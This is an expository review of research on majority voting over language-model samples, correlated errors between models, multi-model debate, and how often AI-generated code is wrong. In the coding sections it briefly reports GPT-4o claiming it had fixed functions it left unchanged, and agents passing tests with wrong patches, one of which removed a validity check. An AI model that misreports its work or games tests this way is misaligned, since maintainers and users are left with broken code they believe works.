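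On GPQA, agreement between samples was least informative for the largest model, GPT-4.1. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Its votes were wrong 52% of the time overall, so knowing that agreement was high would hardly have helped a user. Agreement was more useful for GPT-4.1 mini when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Its votes were wrong 42% of the time overall and 28% of the time when agreement was high.

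Some of the agreement came from an option's position rather than its content. Ding took 48 GPQA questions, reordered their options and sampled again. Voting accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. With so few questions, the size of these drops is uncertain. But mini's winning answer had the same content under every ordering for only 35% of the questions, and both models tended to avoid option D whatever its content. Anyone who uses voting on multiple-choice questions should probably shuffle the options before every sample, so that position errors are spread across different answers.

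The 48% figure needs caveats because the participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which model versions they used. Ding also notes that some GPQA questions appear ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key, which would make a model look confidently wrong when it was right. Still, a smaller rerun with known versions found the same pattern. GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed with each other more than mini's did, while both models were right on 48% of the questions.

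The GPT-4.1 models also do not reason at length unless a prompt asks them to. Ding ran a small check, with 48 GPQA questions and ten samples per question, on Claude models that did reason first. High-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time for Opus 4.7 and 20% for Sonnet 4.6, whose correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.74. How well agreement indicates correctness evidently varies a lot between models, and it is not necessarily better for the larger model in a family.

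Agreement is more dependable as a reason to stop sampling. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stopped once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples than a vote over 50 samples and had the same error rate. If the early samples agree, later ones will rarely change the winner, whether it is right or wrong.

### Errors that repeat every time

The worst case for voting is an error that appears in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model gives at temperature 0 and in all 15 samples at temperature 0.5. This definition is strict, since a wrong answer with a 95% chance of appearing in each sample would appear in all 15 only 46% of the time.

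Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and school science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. They did not establish the cause, but they suggest that misconceptions in the training text may be one. That would fit the imitative falsehoods of TruthfulQA, which a larger model can learn better than a smaller one.

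They then tested several methods of detecting errors. The usual score for such a method is the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. One method draws ten samples, groups them by meaning and treats a wide spread as suspicious. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

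The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since a method that looks for disagreement can't find errors that were selected for having none. Methods that don't look for disagreement also did worse on these errors, which is more informative. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, the average probability of the answer's tokens scored 0.82 on varying errors and 0.63 on self-consistent ones. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.76 and 0.63. Even a small classifier that Tan and colleagues trained on the model's internal activity dropped from 0.92 to 0.79. To a considerable extent, a model processes a mistake it always makes as it would a correct answer.

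A model can also be reliable on one version of a question and fail on a close variant. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their average fell to 85.8% when success required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

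These two figures can be consistent with each other. If a model always fails the same one question in every 28, and each of those questions is in a different family, it gets 96.4% of the questions right but only 85.7% of the families. Voting would not change either number, though it would help if the failures varied between tries. Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that had already made at least one of five models fail, so the scores are little guide to how often errors occur in ordinary use. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

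### What reasoning does to the errors

Many current models reason at length before they answer. This makes them more accurate, but it could also make their remaining errors more alike. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't show whether reasoning has this effect, because the two usually also differ in training data and size. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, a model whose reasoning users can switch on or off without changing its parameters.

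Althoubi drew eight samples for each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks. To measure how far the errors on a problem coincide, take the $n$ wrong samples and let $n_a$ be the number that give the wrong answer $a$. The collision index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

which is the probability that two different wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. Suppose six of the eight samples are wrong, and four of those say 12, one says 15 and one says 20. Then $C$ is $(4 \times 3)/(6 \times 5)$, or 0.4. It would be 1 if all six agreed and 0 if all six differed.

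Reasoning raised the average collision index in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). For the 8-billion-parameter version, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. Reasoning also lets a model solve more problems, so its errors with reasoning come from a different and presumably harder set. To control for this, Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems where the model made at least two errors with reasoning and at least two without. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

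A plausible explanation is that reasoning corrects slips, which lead to different wrong answers, more often than it corrects a misreading of the problem, which leads to the same wrong answer each time. Faulty answer keys may also contribute. If the key is wrong, a model that reasons well will keep reaching the true answer, and the index will count this as a concentrated error.

In Althoubi's tests on MATH-500, moving from one sample to a vote of eight eliminated about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning models and other models. Accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others because the reasoning models made fewer errors to begin with.

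Reasoning has two effects on the vote that roughly cancel. It concentrates errors, which hurts the vote on problems where most samples are wrong, but it also makes such problems rarer. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 36.9% without reasoning to 13.6% with it. On these problems, the vote still found the correct answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% of the time for the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but it could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.10$).

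Agreement was still a fairly good signal of correctness in this experiment, much better than one would expect from Ding's results. With reasoning on, ranking the 8-billion-parameter model's answers by agreement put a right answer above a wrong one 92% of the time on MATH-500 and about 80% of the time on the other four benchmarks. With reasoning off, the figures were 95% and 87%.

The format of the questions explains some of the variation, because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer correctly and nothing in its output distinguishes a lucky guess from knowledge. Google's Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of the GPQA questions right. If it knew a fraction $K$ of the answers and guessed at random among four options on the rest, then $K + (1-K)/4 = 0.386$, which makes $K$ about 0.18. More than half of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses. Althoubi calculates that in this situation no confidence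 signal could rank a right answer above a wrong one more than 73.5% of the time. Agreement among the model's repeated answers did so 60.5% of the time.

### Weighting the votes by confidence

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tried to make more trustworthy samples count for more by weighting each of PaLM's votes by the probability of its text, adjusted for length. Accuracy on the grade-school problems was 74.1%, against 74.4% for a plain count. PaLM had given nearly the same adjusted probability to right and wrong solutions.

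Althoubi tested seven methods that weighted votes by signals such as token probabilities, the length of the reasoning or the number of hedging words, or by a combination of six signals. Over eight models and five benchmarks, this gave 280 comparisons with plain voting. None showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, five did, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

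Weighting could rarely help because the weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. A signal can also reverse its meaning: in the combined method for the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the answer token counted in favor of an answer when reasoning was off and against it when reasoning was on. After a model has reasoned to an answer, that probability may mostly measure how strongly the reasoning supports that answer.

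These results cover votes over eight answers, where weighting can make little difference. They also don't rule out methods that discard the least confident answers before counting.

### Where voting helps and where it hurts

Voting helps most when a model can solve a problem but often makes mistakes. This was true of PaLM on grade-school mathematics and of the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues let reason before answering. Voting on such problems carries little risk. In Althoubi's data, when the model mostly got a problem right, the vote was wrong at most 0.2% of the time.

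Voting achieves nothing when the samples already agree, or when the model can't produce the right answer at all. Samples agree more often as models improve on a given type of question, and each extra sample still costs as much as the first. A different kind of check is a better use of the money for someone who wants to know whether a unanimous answer is right.

On hard questions, voting can do real damage. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) is the clearest demonstration.

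*When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports results for two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. On the worst-affected questions, that chance fell by 46 or 47 percentage points. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

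The long-run rule explains how both can be true. Suppose a model is right with probability 0.2 on three questions, where its most likely answer is wrong, and 0.5 on two others, where its most likely answer is right. With enough votes, its accuracy falls to zero on the three and rises to 100% on the two. Accuracy falls on most of the questions, but the average rises from 32% to 40% because each of the three loses only 20 percentage points, while each of the two gains 50.

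Voting still makes sense in this case for maximizing the total score, but anyone who takes a large majority as proof will be misled on most of the questions. According to Althoubi, the same study tried three signals for identifying in advance which questions to exempt from the vote without an outside check, and all three failed.

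## Agreement among different models

Someone who doubts a model's answer can ask another company's model the same question. How much this helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each gets 80% of a set of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both give the right answer 64% of the time and both give the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time. An answer they agree on is then wrong 2% of the time.

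Now suppose that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and when both are wrong they choose the same option 60% of the time. Researchers have measured values about this high. The models then agree on the right answer 72% of the time and on a wrong one 7.2% of the time, so an agreed answer is wrong 9% of the time. The second model's agreement still lowers the risk of error from 20% to 9%, but someone who assumed the errors were independent would put the risk at 2%.

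### The effective number of votes

Condorcet's theorem assumes independent voters, and we can calculate part of what correlation costs. Take $N$ voters who are each right with probability $p$. Let $X_i$ be 1 if voter $i$ is right and 0 if not, so that each $X_i$ has variance $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$. If the average correlation between two voters is $r$, the average covariance of a pair is $r\sigma^2$. The variance of the share of right votes is the sum of $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances, divided by $N^2$:

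$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\,r\sigma^2}{N^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)r\bigr)$$

For $n$ independent voters the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.3$, eight votes have an effective number of 8/3.1, or about 2.6. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) uses this case to explain why extra votes can help less than expected. Each added voter helps less than the one before, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which is about 3.3 here. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives the formula in the same way and notes that at $r = 0.1$ even a thousand voters are worth only about ten.

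The formula describes how much the share of right votes varies, not how often the majority is right. Two large groups of models could each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time on average, with the models in a group voting independently on any given question and having the same chance of being right. In the first group, that chance is 0.8 on most questions but 0.3 on a fifth of them, where something misleads every model. In the second, it is 0.97 on 36% of the questions and 0.55 on the rest. The correlation is 0.19 in both groups, so neither is ever equivalent to more than about five independent votes. Yet with enough models voting, the majority is wrong on 20% of the questions in the first group and almost none in the second.

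Aksu proves the general rule. Let $S$ stand for everything the voters have in common on a question, and let $p(S)$ be each voter's chance of being right given $S$. If the votes are independent once $S$ is fixed, and $p(S)$ is never exactly 1/2, then

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\Pr(\text{majority wrong}) = \Pr\bigl(p(S) < \tfrac12\bigr)$$

A shared cause that makes most voters more likely to be wrong than right sets a minimum error rate that adding voters cannot lower. If the shared cause only makes some questions harder, and the right answer is still more likely than the wrong one, the vote just needs more voters to reach the same accuracy.

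### How strongly models' errors are correlated

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation among models that judged which of two answers was better. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts. The last effective number in the table comes from applying the formula to the reported correlation.

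| Source | Voters | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges (5 small open models, 2 prompts each) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 30 draws from different small models | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |

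Using different models did help with the numerical estimates, where two draws from the same model correlated at 0.91. The forecasting correlation probably overstates how similar the models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* contrasts it with 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but some correlation is unavoidable when error is measured as the gap between a forecast and the outcome. Two forecasters who both give an event a 60% chance make the same error whether or not it occurs, even if they relied on entirely different evidence.

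The judges' results bear more directly on whether it helps to ask a second company's model. On 400 comparisons, the errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42 on average, and those of three Gemini models at 0.40, so using models from different companies did not reduce the correlation. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. A vote among the three was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 92% for the average judge. On 300 comparisons about safety, the vote did worse than the average judge, at 68% against 71%.

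Mistakes in the reference answers may explain part of this. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, and three judges otherwise erred independently on 5% of the comparisons, their measured errors would still correlate at about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the reference answers hardly changed the correlation among their ten weaker judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the comparisons, and a few wrong reference answers raise the correlation far more when judges rarely err.

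Weaker models make different mistakes from the leading ones, so adding them raises the effective number of votes. In the same experiment, adding five small open models to six leading ones raised it from 1.9 to 3.8, but accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, below the 93.3% of the three judges from different companies. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a more varied group does better. A mixed group with an average accuracy of 72% gets a question about nerve cells right, while a group with an average of 81% gets it wrong because nearly all its GPT models make the same error. Whether variety is worth the loss in accuracy depends on the models, and testing this requires questions with known answers.

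*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering over 350 models. It uses answers from 349 and 71 models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, and from 20 models that matched 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on four-option questions would agree a third of the time. Models with the same architecture or provider had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

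A figure like 60% depends partly on the questions. Suppose that one wrong option attracts 70% of everyone who errs, and the other two attract 15% each. Two people answering independently would then choose the same wrong option 53.5% of the time when both were wrong. This is why *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares the agreement between two models with how often the remaining models choose the same wrong answer to that question. The adjustment helps identify models that are unusually alike. It matters much less for deciding whether to trust an agreed answer, because a tempting wrong option misleads the group whether or not its models are unusually alike.

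More accurate models might share more of their errors because improvement removes scattered slips first, as Althoubi's results suggest for reasoning within one model. The remaining errors include those on questions that have a misleading option or need information no model has. None of these experiments establishes the cause.

### Five voting rules without a checker

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether any way of combining answers can replace a checker. They used five open models: Gemma-3-4B, GPT-oss-20B, GPT-oss-120B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. Each question had two possible answers. There were 100 factual questions from BoolQ, 100 about common sense, 100 about events after the models' training data ended, and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. For each question and type of prompt, they drew 25 samples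 from each model at each of two temperatures, 0.7 and 1.0. Pooling the models at the higher temperature gave 125 votes per question.

They compared the majority vote with four other rules:

- The highest-confidence rule takes the answer from the sample that reports the most confidence.
- The confidence-weighted vote counts each sample in proportion to its reported confidence.
- The prediction-weighted vote gives more weight to answers that the models expect to be popular.
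- The "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed the surprisingly popular rule in 2017 for questions where most people are wrong and an informed minority knows it. Ask a crowd whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% say yes and expect 95% of the crowd to agree with them. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know the common mistake, so they expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is

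$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.80 = 0.92$$

Only 80% actually say "yes". The crowd predicted that 8% would say "no", but 20% do, so the rule picks "no", which is right. A majority vote would have picked "yes". The rule needs voters who know the answer and expect others to get it wrong. If every voter shares the misconception, their predictions won't reveal it.

None of the five rules consistently did better than a single sample. Every rule was at chance on the questions about future events, and on Humanity's Last Exam, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report 5.7% accuracy (2 of 35 questions). Reversing the surprisingly popular rule's recommendation was right on 80% of those questions. The models predicted how other models would vote much better than they identified the right answer, and their stated confidence tracked agreement about as closely as it tracked accuracy.

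The researchers tested whether models agree even when there is nothing to know. They generated 10,000 random 32-character strings and asked the models to choose A, B, C or D after reading each one. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree as often as their overall preferences for each letter would predict and 1 if they always agree. Some pairs reached 0.35. A shared preference for option A can't explain this, since kappa corrects for it. The models must have been reacting to the strings in similar ways, perhaps by choosing a letter that appeared in them. The experiment shows that models can agree without any shared knowledge, but it provides little evidence of how much of their agreement on real questions comes from such similar reactions and how much from training on the same mistakes.

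The paper concludes that, without a checker, extra samples merely reinforce shared misconceptions. This goes beyond its evidence, largely because of how the questions were selected. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that leading models of the time had failed. Models that all fail a yes-or-no question have given the same wrong answer, so the selection guarantees a false consensus among those models. Five other models also did far worse than chance, which is good evidence that different models share errors, but it doesn't show how often a consensus is wrong on questions not selected this way. The selection also explains the 80%, since reversing almost any voting rule works well on questions that models tend to get wrong.

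The other sets have problems too. On the future events, single samples were right 49 to 53% of the time, so they contained hardly any knowledge for a vote to bring out. On the common-sense questions, GPT-oss-20B was right in 62.5% of single samples, but its majority vote was right on only 38.9% of questions, and two other models showed similar drops. A drop like this can happen only if the samples were split fairly evenly on most of the questions the vote got wrong. Such close votes should often change from batch to batch, but the most common answer changed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases, so a scoring error seems likely. On BoolQ, which has neither of these problems, voting over one model's samples raised accuracy by 6 points for GPT-oss-20B and 2 for Qwen3-32B, and made no difference for the other three.

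Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also drew 200 samples for each of 128 problems from MATH and 128 from AIME. Depending on the model, the most frequent answer was wrong on 3.9 to 25.8% of the MATH problems. Voting therefore usually found the right answer on MATH without a checker, which was needed only to score the answers afterwards. This contradicts their explanation that voting works in mathematics because checkers filter out the wrong answers. On AIME, the most frequent answer was wrong on 3.9 to 75.8% of the problems, so the success of voting there depended heavily on the model.

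Their mathematics data give more reason to distrust consensus than the yes-or-no questions do. When several models failed a MATH problem, they reached the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Such agreement would be unsurprising on a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer, but a mathematics problem has countless wrong answers. Models that reach the same one have probably made the same reasoning mistake, unless the answer key is wrong.

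### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) uses more ordinary questions, which were not selected for being hard for models. Students and the project's legal team wrote them, and specialists reviewed them. Fifteen models answered 305 four-option questions at temperature 0, without internet access. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. Models that failed the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

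Majority voting helps someone who does not know which model is best. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model was right only 74.6% of the time, so someone picking a model at random would gain almost ten points on average by polling all 15 instead. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows the best model. Finding that model requires questions with known answers, and once someone has those, the weaker models mostly hurt the vote because each counts as much as Gemini.

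They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answer. The number doesn't support this, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

The hardest questions show how different models' errors can share a cause. All 15 models missed five questions, and 14 missed each of another five. Some of these questions were about a resolution that the models had not been given. One depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for their training data, and on two others the right answer was "both" or "none of the above". One had a flawed option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Another model of the same kind would probably miss these questions too, but someone who had the resolution or the ruling might not.

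### Letting models debate

Models can also respond to each other's answers, instead of only having their votes counted. Usually, several models answer a question, then each reads all the answers and answers again. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until they agree. A model that made a mistake can correct it after reading a better solution, but a model that was right can also switch to a wrong answer.

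Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, analysed this mathematically. They assume that a model first infers an underlying idea $\theta$ from what it reads and then writes a reply that depends only on that idea. After it has read the replies $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the weight it gives to each idea is its original weight multiplied by

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

Every reply counts as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose one idea is right, another is wrong, and each reply is twice as likely if the idea it supports is true. If five of eight replies support the wrong idea, the odds shift towards it by a factor of $2^5/2^3 = 4$. If 50 of 80 do, the factor is $2^{20}$, about a million, and the model's own view of the question has almost no effect.

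Estornell and Liu prove that when all the debaters are copies of one model, the chance that a further round changes the leading idea approaches zero as the group grows. They also prove that the expected accuracy of a debate falls as more of the models share a misconception. These results reflect the real danger of counting replies with a common origin as if they were independent. Experiments are needed to determine how closely actual models follow the formula.

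*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) reports such experiments, mostly with small open models, on school science questions and on TruthfulQA. Groups that began mostly right nearly always ended right. On TruthfulQA, groups that began mostly wrong reached a correct consensus at most 32% of the time, against 71 to 100% for the other groups. The threshold between these outcomes was roughly 36 to 39% of the models being right at the start. It can be below half because the wrong answers may be split between several options. Increasing the group from 6 models to 24 did not help. Mixed groups scored 60 to 66%, below the 71 to 77% of their best member. A correct minority lost at least 71% of the time, though only a handful of questions tested this.

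Hu also explains why it is hard to keep the good changes to a model's answers and block the bad ones. A change is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so a filter for harmful changes would have to detect whether the first answer was right, which is most of the original problem. The best signals Hu found ranked a right answer above a wrong one 64 to 89% of the time, depending on the model and the questions.

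These models saw only how many others had chosen each option, without any arguments, so the experiments are closer to peer pressure than to debate. Exchanging reasoning seems to work better, at least in mathematics. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared debate followed by a vote with plain voting over repeated samples, using small Llama and Qwen models. Debate raised accuracy from 80.8% to 83.5% on grade-school problems and from 12.5% to 19.3% on harder competition problems, but lowered it from 68.3% to 67.6% on a broad test of knowledge. We would expect this if reading another model's answer can help a model find a mistake in a calculation but can't help it find a missing fact.

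Yang and colleagues improved the results further by ignoring the vote count where solutions disagreed. Their method finds the step where two solutions diverge and has another model judge which continuation is better supported. On grade-school problems where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, it chose the right answer 65% of the time, while a majority vote by definition never does. They trained the judging model on problems with known answers, so the improvement does not come from discussion alone.

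### Programs written by different models

Chen and Avizienis described N-version programming in 1978 as a way to make software more reliable. Several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, all the programs run on the same input, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. Voting on the outputs for one input at a time avoids the obstacle that Yu and colleagues saw to voting on code, because nobody has to decide whether two programs are equivalent.

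The method works well only if the programs fail on different inputs. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested this with independently written programs, which often failed on the same inputs. The programmers had read ambiguous parts of the specification in the same way and relied on similar designs and reasoning, according to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026). Several versions also cost several times as much as one, so engineers have mostly used the method for systems where a failure would be very serious, such as railway signalling.

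Language models remove most of the cost, so the main question is again whether programs fail independently. Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt and five samples of each combination. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, as engineers would before putting a program to use. They compared how often two programs failed the same test with how often this would happen by chance. If one program fails $F_i$ of $T$ tests and another fails $F_j$, the expected number of shared failures by chance is $F_iF_j/T$. Two programs that each fail 4 of 10 tests would share 1.6 failures on average, and sharing all four would be three standard deviations above that.

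The average excess was 2.0 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and 3.4 on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. Some of this comes from the tests rather than the programs, because a very large input can make otherwise unrelated programs fail. But a shared failure affects a vote in the same way whatever its cause.

Voting raised the average reliability (the chance of passing every test) from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. With five programs, the gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-oss-120B, which had a reliability of 0.98 alone. The best pairing, which combined it with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97.

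The simulated vote may understate the benefit of using several versions, because it counts a test as failed whenever most of the programs fail it. If three programs give three different wrong outputs, a real system would detect the disagreement and could stop or request help. The failure goes unnoticed only when a majority gives the same wrong output.

Unlike Kim and colleagues, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. They inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that many weaker models made the same simple errors, which stronger ones avoided. In one problem, 254 programs ran out of time on large inputs because they counted step by step instead of using a direct formula. Four models had written 209 of these programs, and the strongest models had written none. Failures that looked different could also have the same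 cause. In another problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of looking only at overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged in it.

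## How often fluent code is wrong

Code from a language model usually looks competent, with sensible variable names, tidy comments and often a confident explanation. It is easier to check than prose because a computer can run it. But the share of code that turns out to be wrong depends heavily on the standard used. The standard may be that a program parses, passes the tests that came with the task, passes harder tests, satisfies the project's maintainers, or has no known security flaw. Many programs that meet one of these standards fail another.

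### Early results with ChatGPT and GPT-4

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024) checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and found incorrect information in 52% of them. This is not the rate of broken programs, because false statements in the explanations counted as errors too. Twelve programmers also compared ChatGPT's answers with ones that people had written. They overlooked the errors in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, and preferred its answers 35% of the time because these were thorough and well phrased.

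In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) added tests to HumanEval, a benchmark widely used at the time, which has 164 short Python problems and originally had about eight tests for each. For this project, called EvalPlus, they had a model write more test inputs, altered those inputs automatically to make others, and ran a reference solution to find the right outputs. This gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so 20 of the 145 programs that had passed the original tests were wrong.

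Models have since become much better at producing code that works. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that four leading models of mid-2026 solved 83 to 95% of a set of coding tasks, compared with 44 to 61% for an earlier generation. The error rates from 2023 are therefore out of date. For some standards, though, nobody seems to have published a good measurement of the newest models.

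### Code that parses

Current models rarely make syntax errors. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter But Not Safer* (2026) reports that nearly 100% of generated code compiles. Veracode, which sells tools for finding security flaws, tested 11 models on 80 tasks in that round of testing.

Changing an existing project is harder, because the new code must use functions and variables that the project has. Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, asked GPT-4o, Ministral3 (14 billion parameters) and Qwen3-Coder (30 billion) to make 212 small changes that people had already made to eight open-source C projects. Depending on the model, 2 to 32 of the changes (1 to 15%) did not compile.

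One task was to write a function that returns the number of elements in an object. All three models wrote neat, short code, but two called a nonexistent function named "hashtable_size", and the third read a field that the project's data structure did not have. The task description also said to return 0 if the input was not an object. All three models did so, while the human programmer's version returned −1. Grading the models against the human version would have penalized them for this difference, although only they had followed the description on this point.

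### Passing the given tests

Chong and colleagues ran the projects' own tests on 98 to 143 of each model's changes, and 71.8 to 86.7% of those passed. The remaining changes did not compile or had no usable tests, so the pass rate among tested changes overstates how well the models did. Even a model with both the most tested changes and the highest pass rate would have passed tests on fewer than 60% of the 212 tasks.

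The failures included incomplete fixes, patches that deleted unrelated code and patches that changed nothing. In one case, GPT-4o left three faulty functions unchanged and confidently stated that it had fixed them. These results understate what AI can do now, because none of the three models was a leading one when the paper came out in April 2026, and each had a single attempt with no chance to compile its code or see an error message.

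Most research on larger tasks uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 Python projects. OpenAI hired 93 developers to remove unsuitable problems from a larger collection. For each problem, an agent (a model that can read files, edit them and run commands) receives the project's code and a user's report of what is wrong. It returns a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs tests that the project's developers wrote or updated when they fixed the problem. By the end of 2025, the best agent's patches passed the tests for 78.8% of the problems.

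### Passing stronger tests

SWE-bench Verified can accept a wrong patch, partly because it runs only the test files that developers changed in the original fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on 877 passing patches from three agents (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands). Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) broke something that the project's other tests already covered.

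The study then used a method called PatchDiff to look for errors that no existing test would catch. PatchDiff compares each patch with the developers' own fix. It prompts a small model, GPT-4o mini, to write tests that pass with one version of the code and fail with the other, and runs each test 20 times on both versions to discard unreliable ones. It found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%.

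One of these patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. Users had reported that creating a point in the plane could fail with an error about imaginary coordinates when there were none. This happened only when a setting called "evaluate" was off. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off. This removed the false error and the tests passed, but users could now create points that had imaginary coordinates. The developers had fixed the check instead.

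The 29.6% is not an error rate, because a patch that behaves differently is not always wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right. They could not decide about the other 51, often because the problem report did not specify what should happen where the two versions differed.

From this they estimate that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong. We can roughly reproduce the estimate by applying the rate of 22 in 77 to the 260 patches, which gives about 74 wrong patches. Another 23 patches failed the wider developer tests without PatchDiff finding a difference, which brings the total to 97 of 877. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the same calculation would give 31%. The uncertainty comes mostly from vague problem reports, so more testing would not remove it.

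Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, applied harder tests to more recent agents. They used GPT-5 to strengthen the benchmark. GPT-5 first wrote tests for code that a fix affects but the existing tests never run. It then wrote subtly wrong patches that passed every existing test, followed by new tests to catch them.

Stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or 19.8%. The patches came from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. In one task, the code had to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original tests used only text passwords, so 25 patches passed without converting other types, such as numbers, to text.

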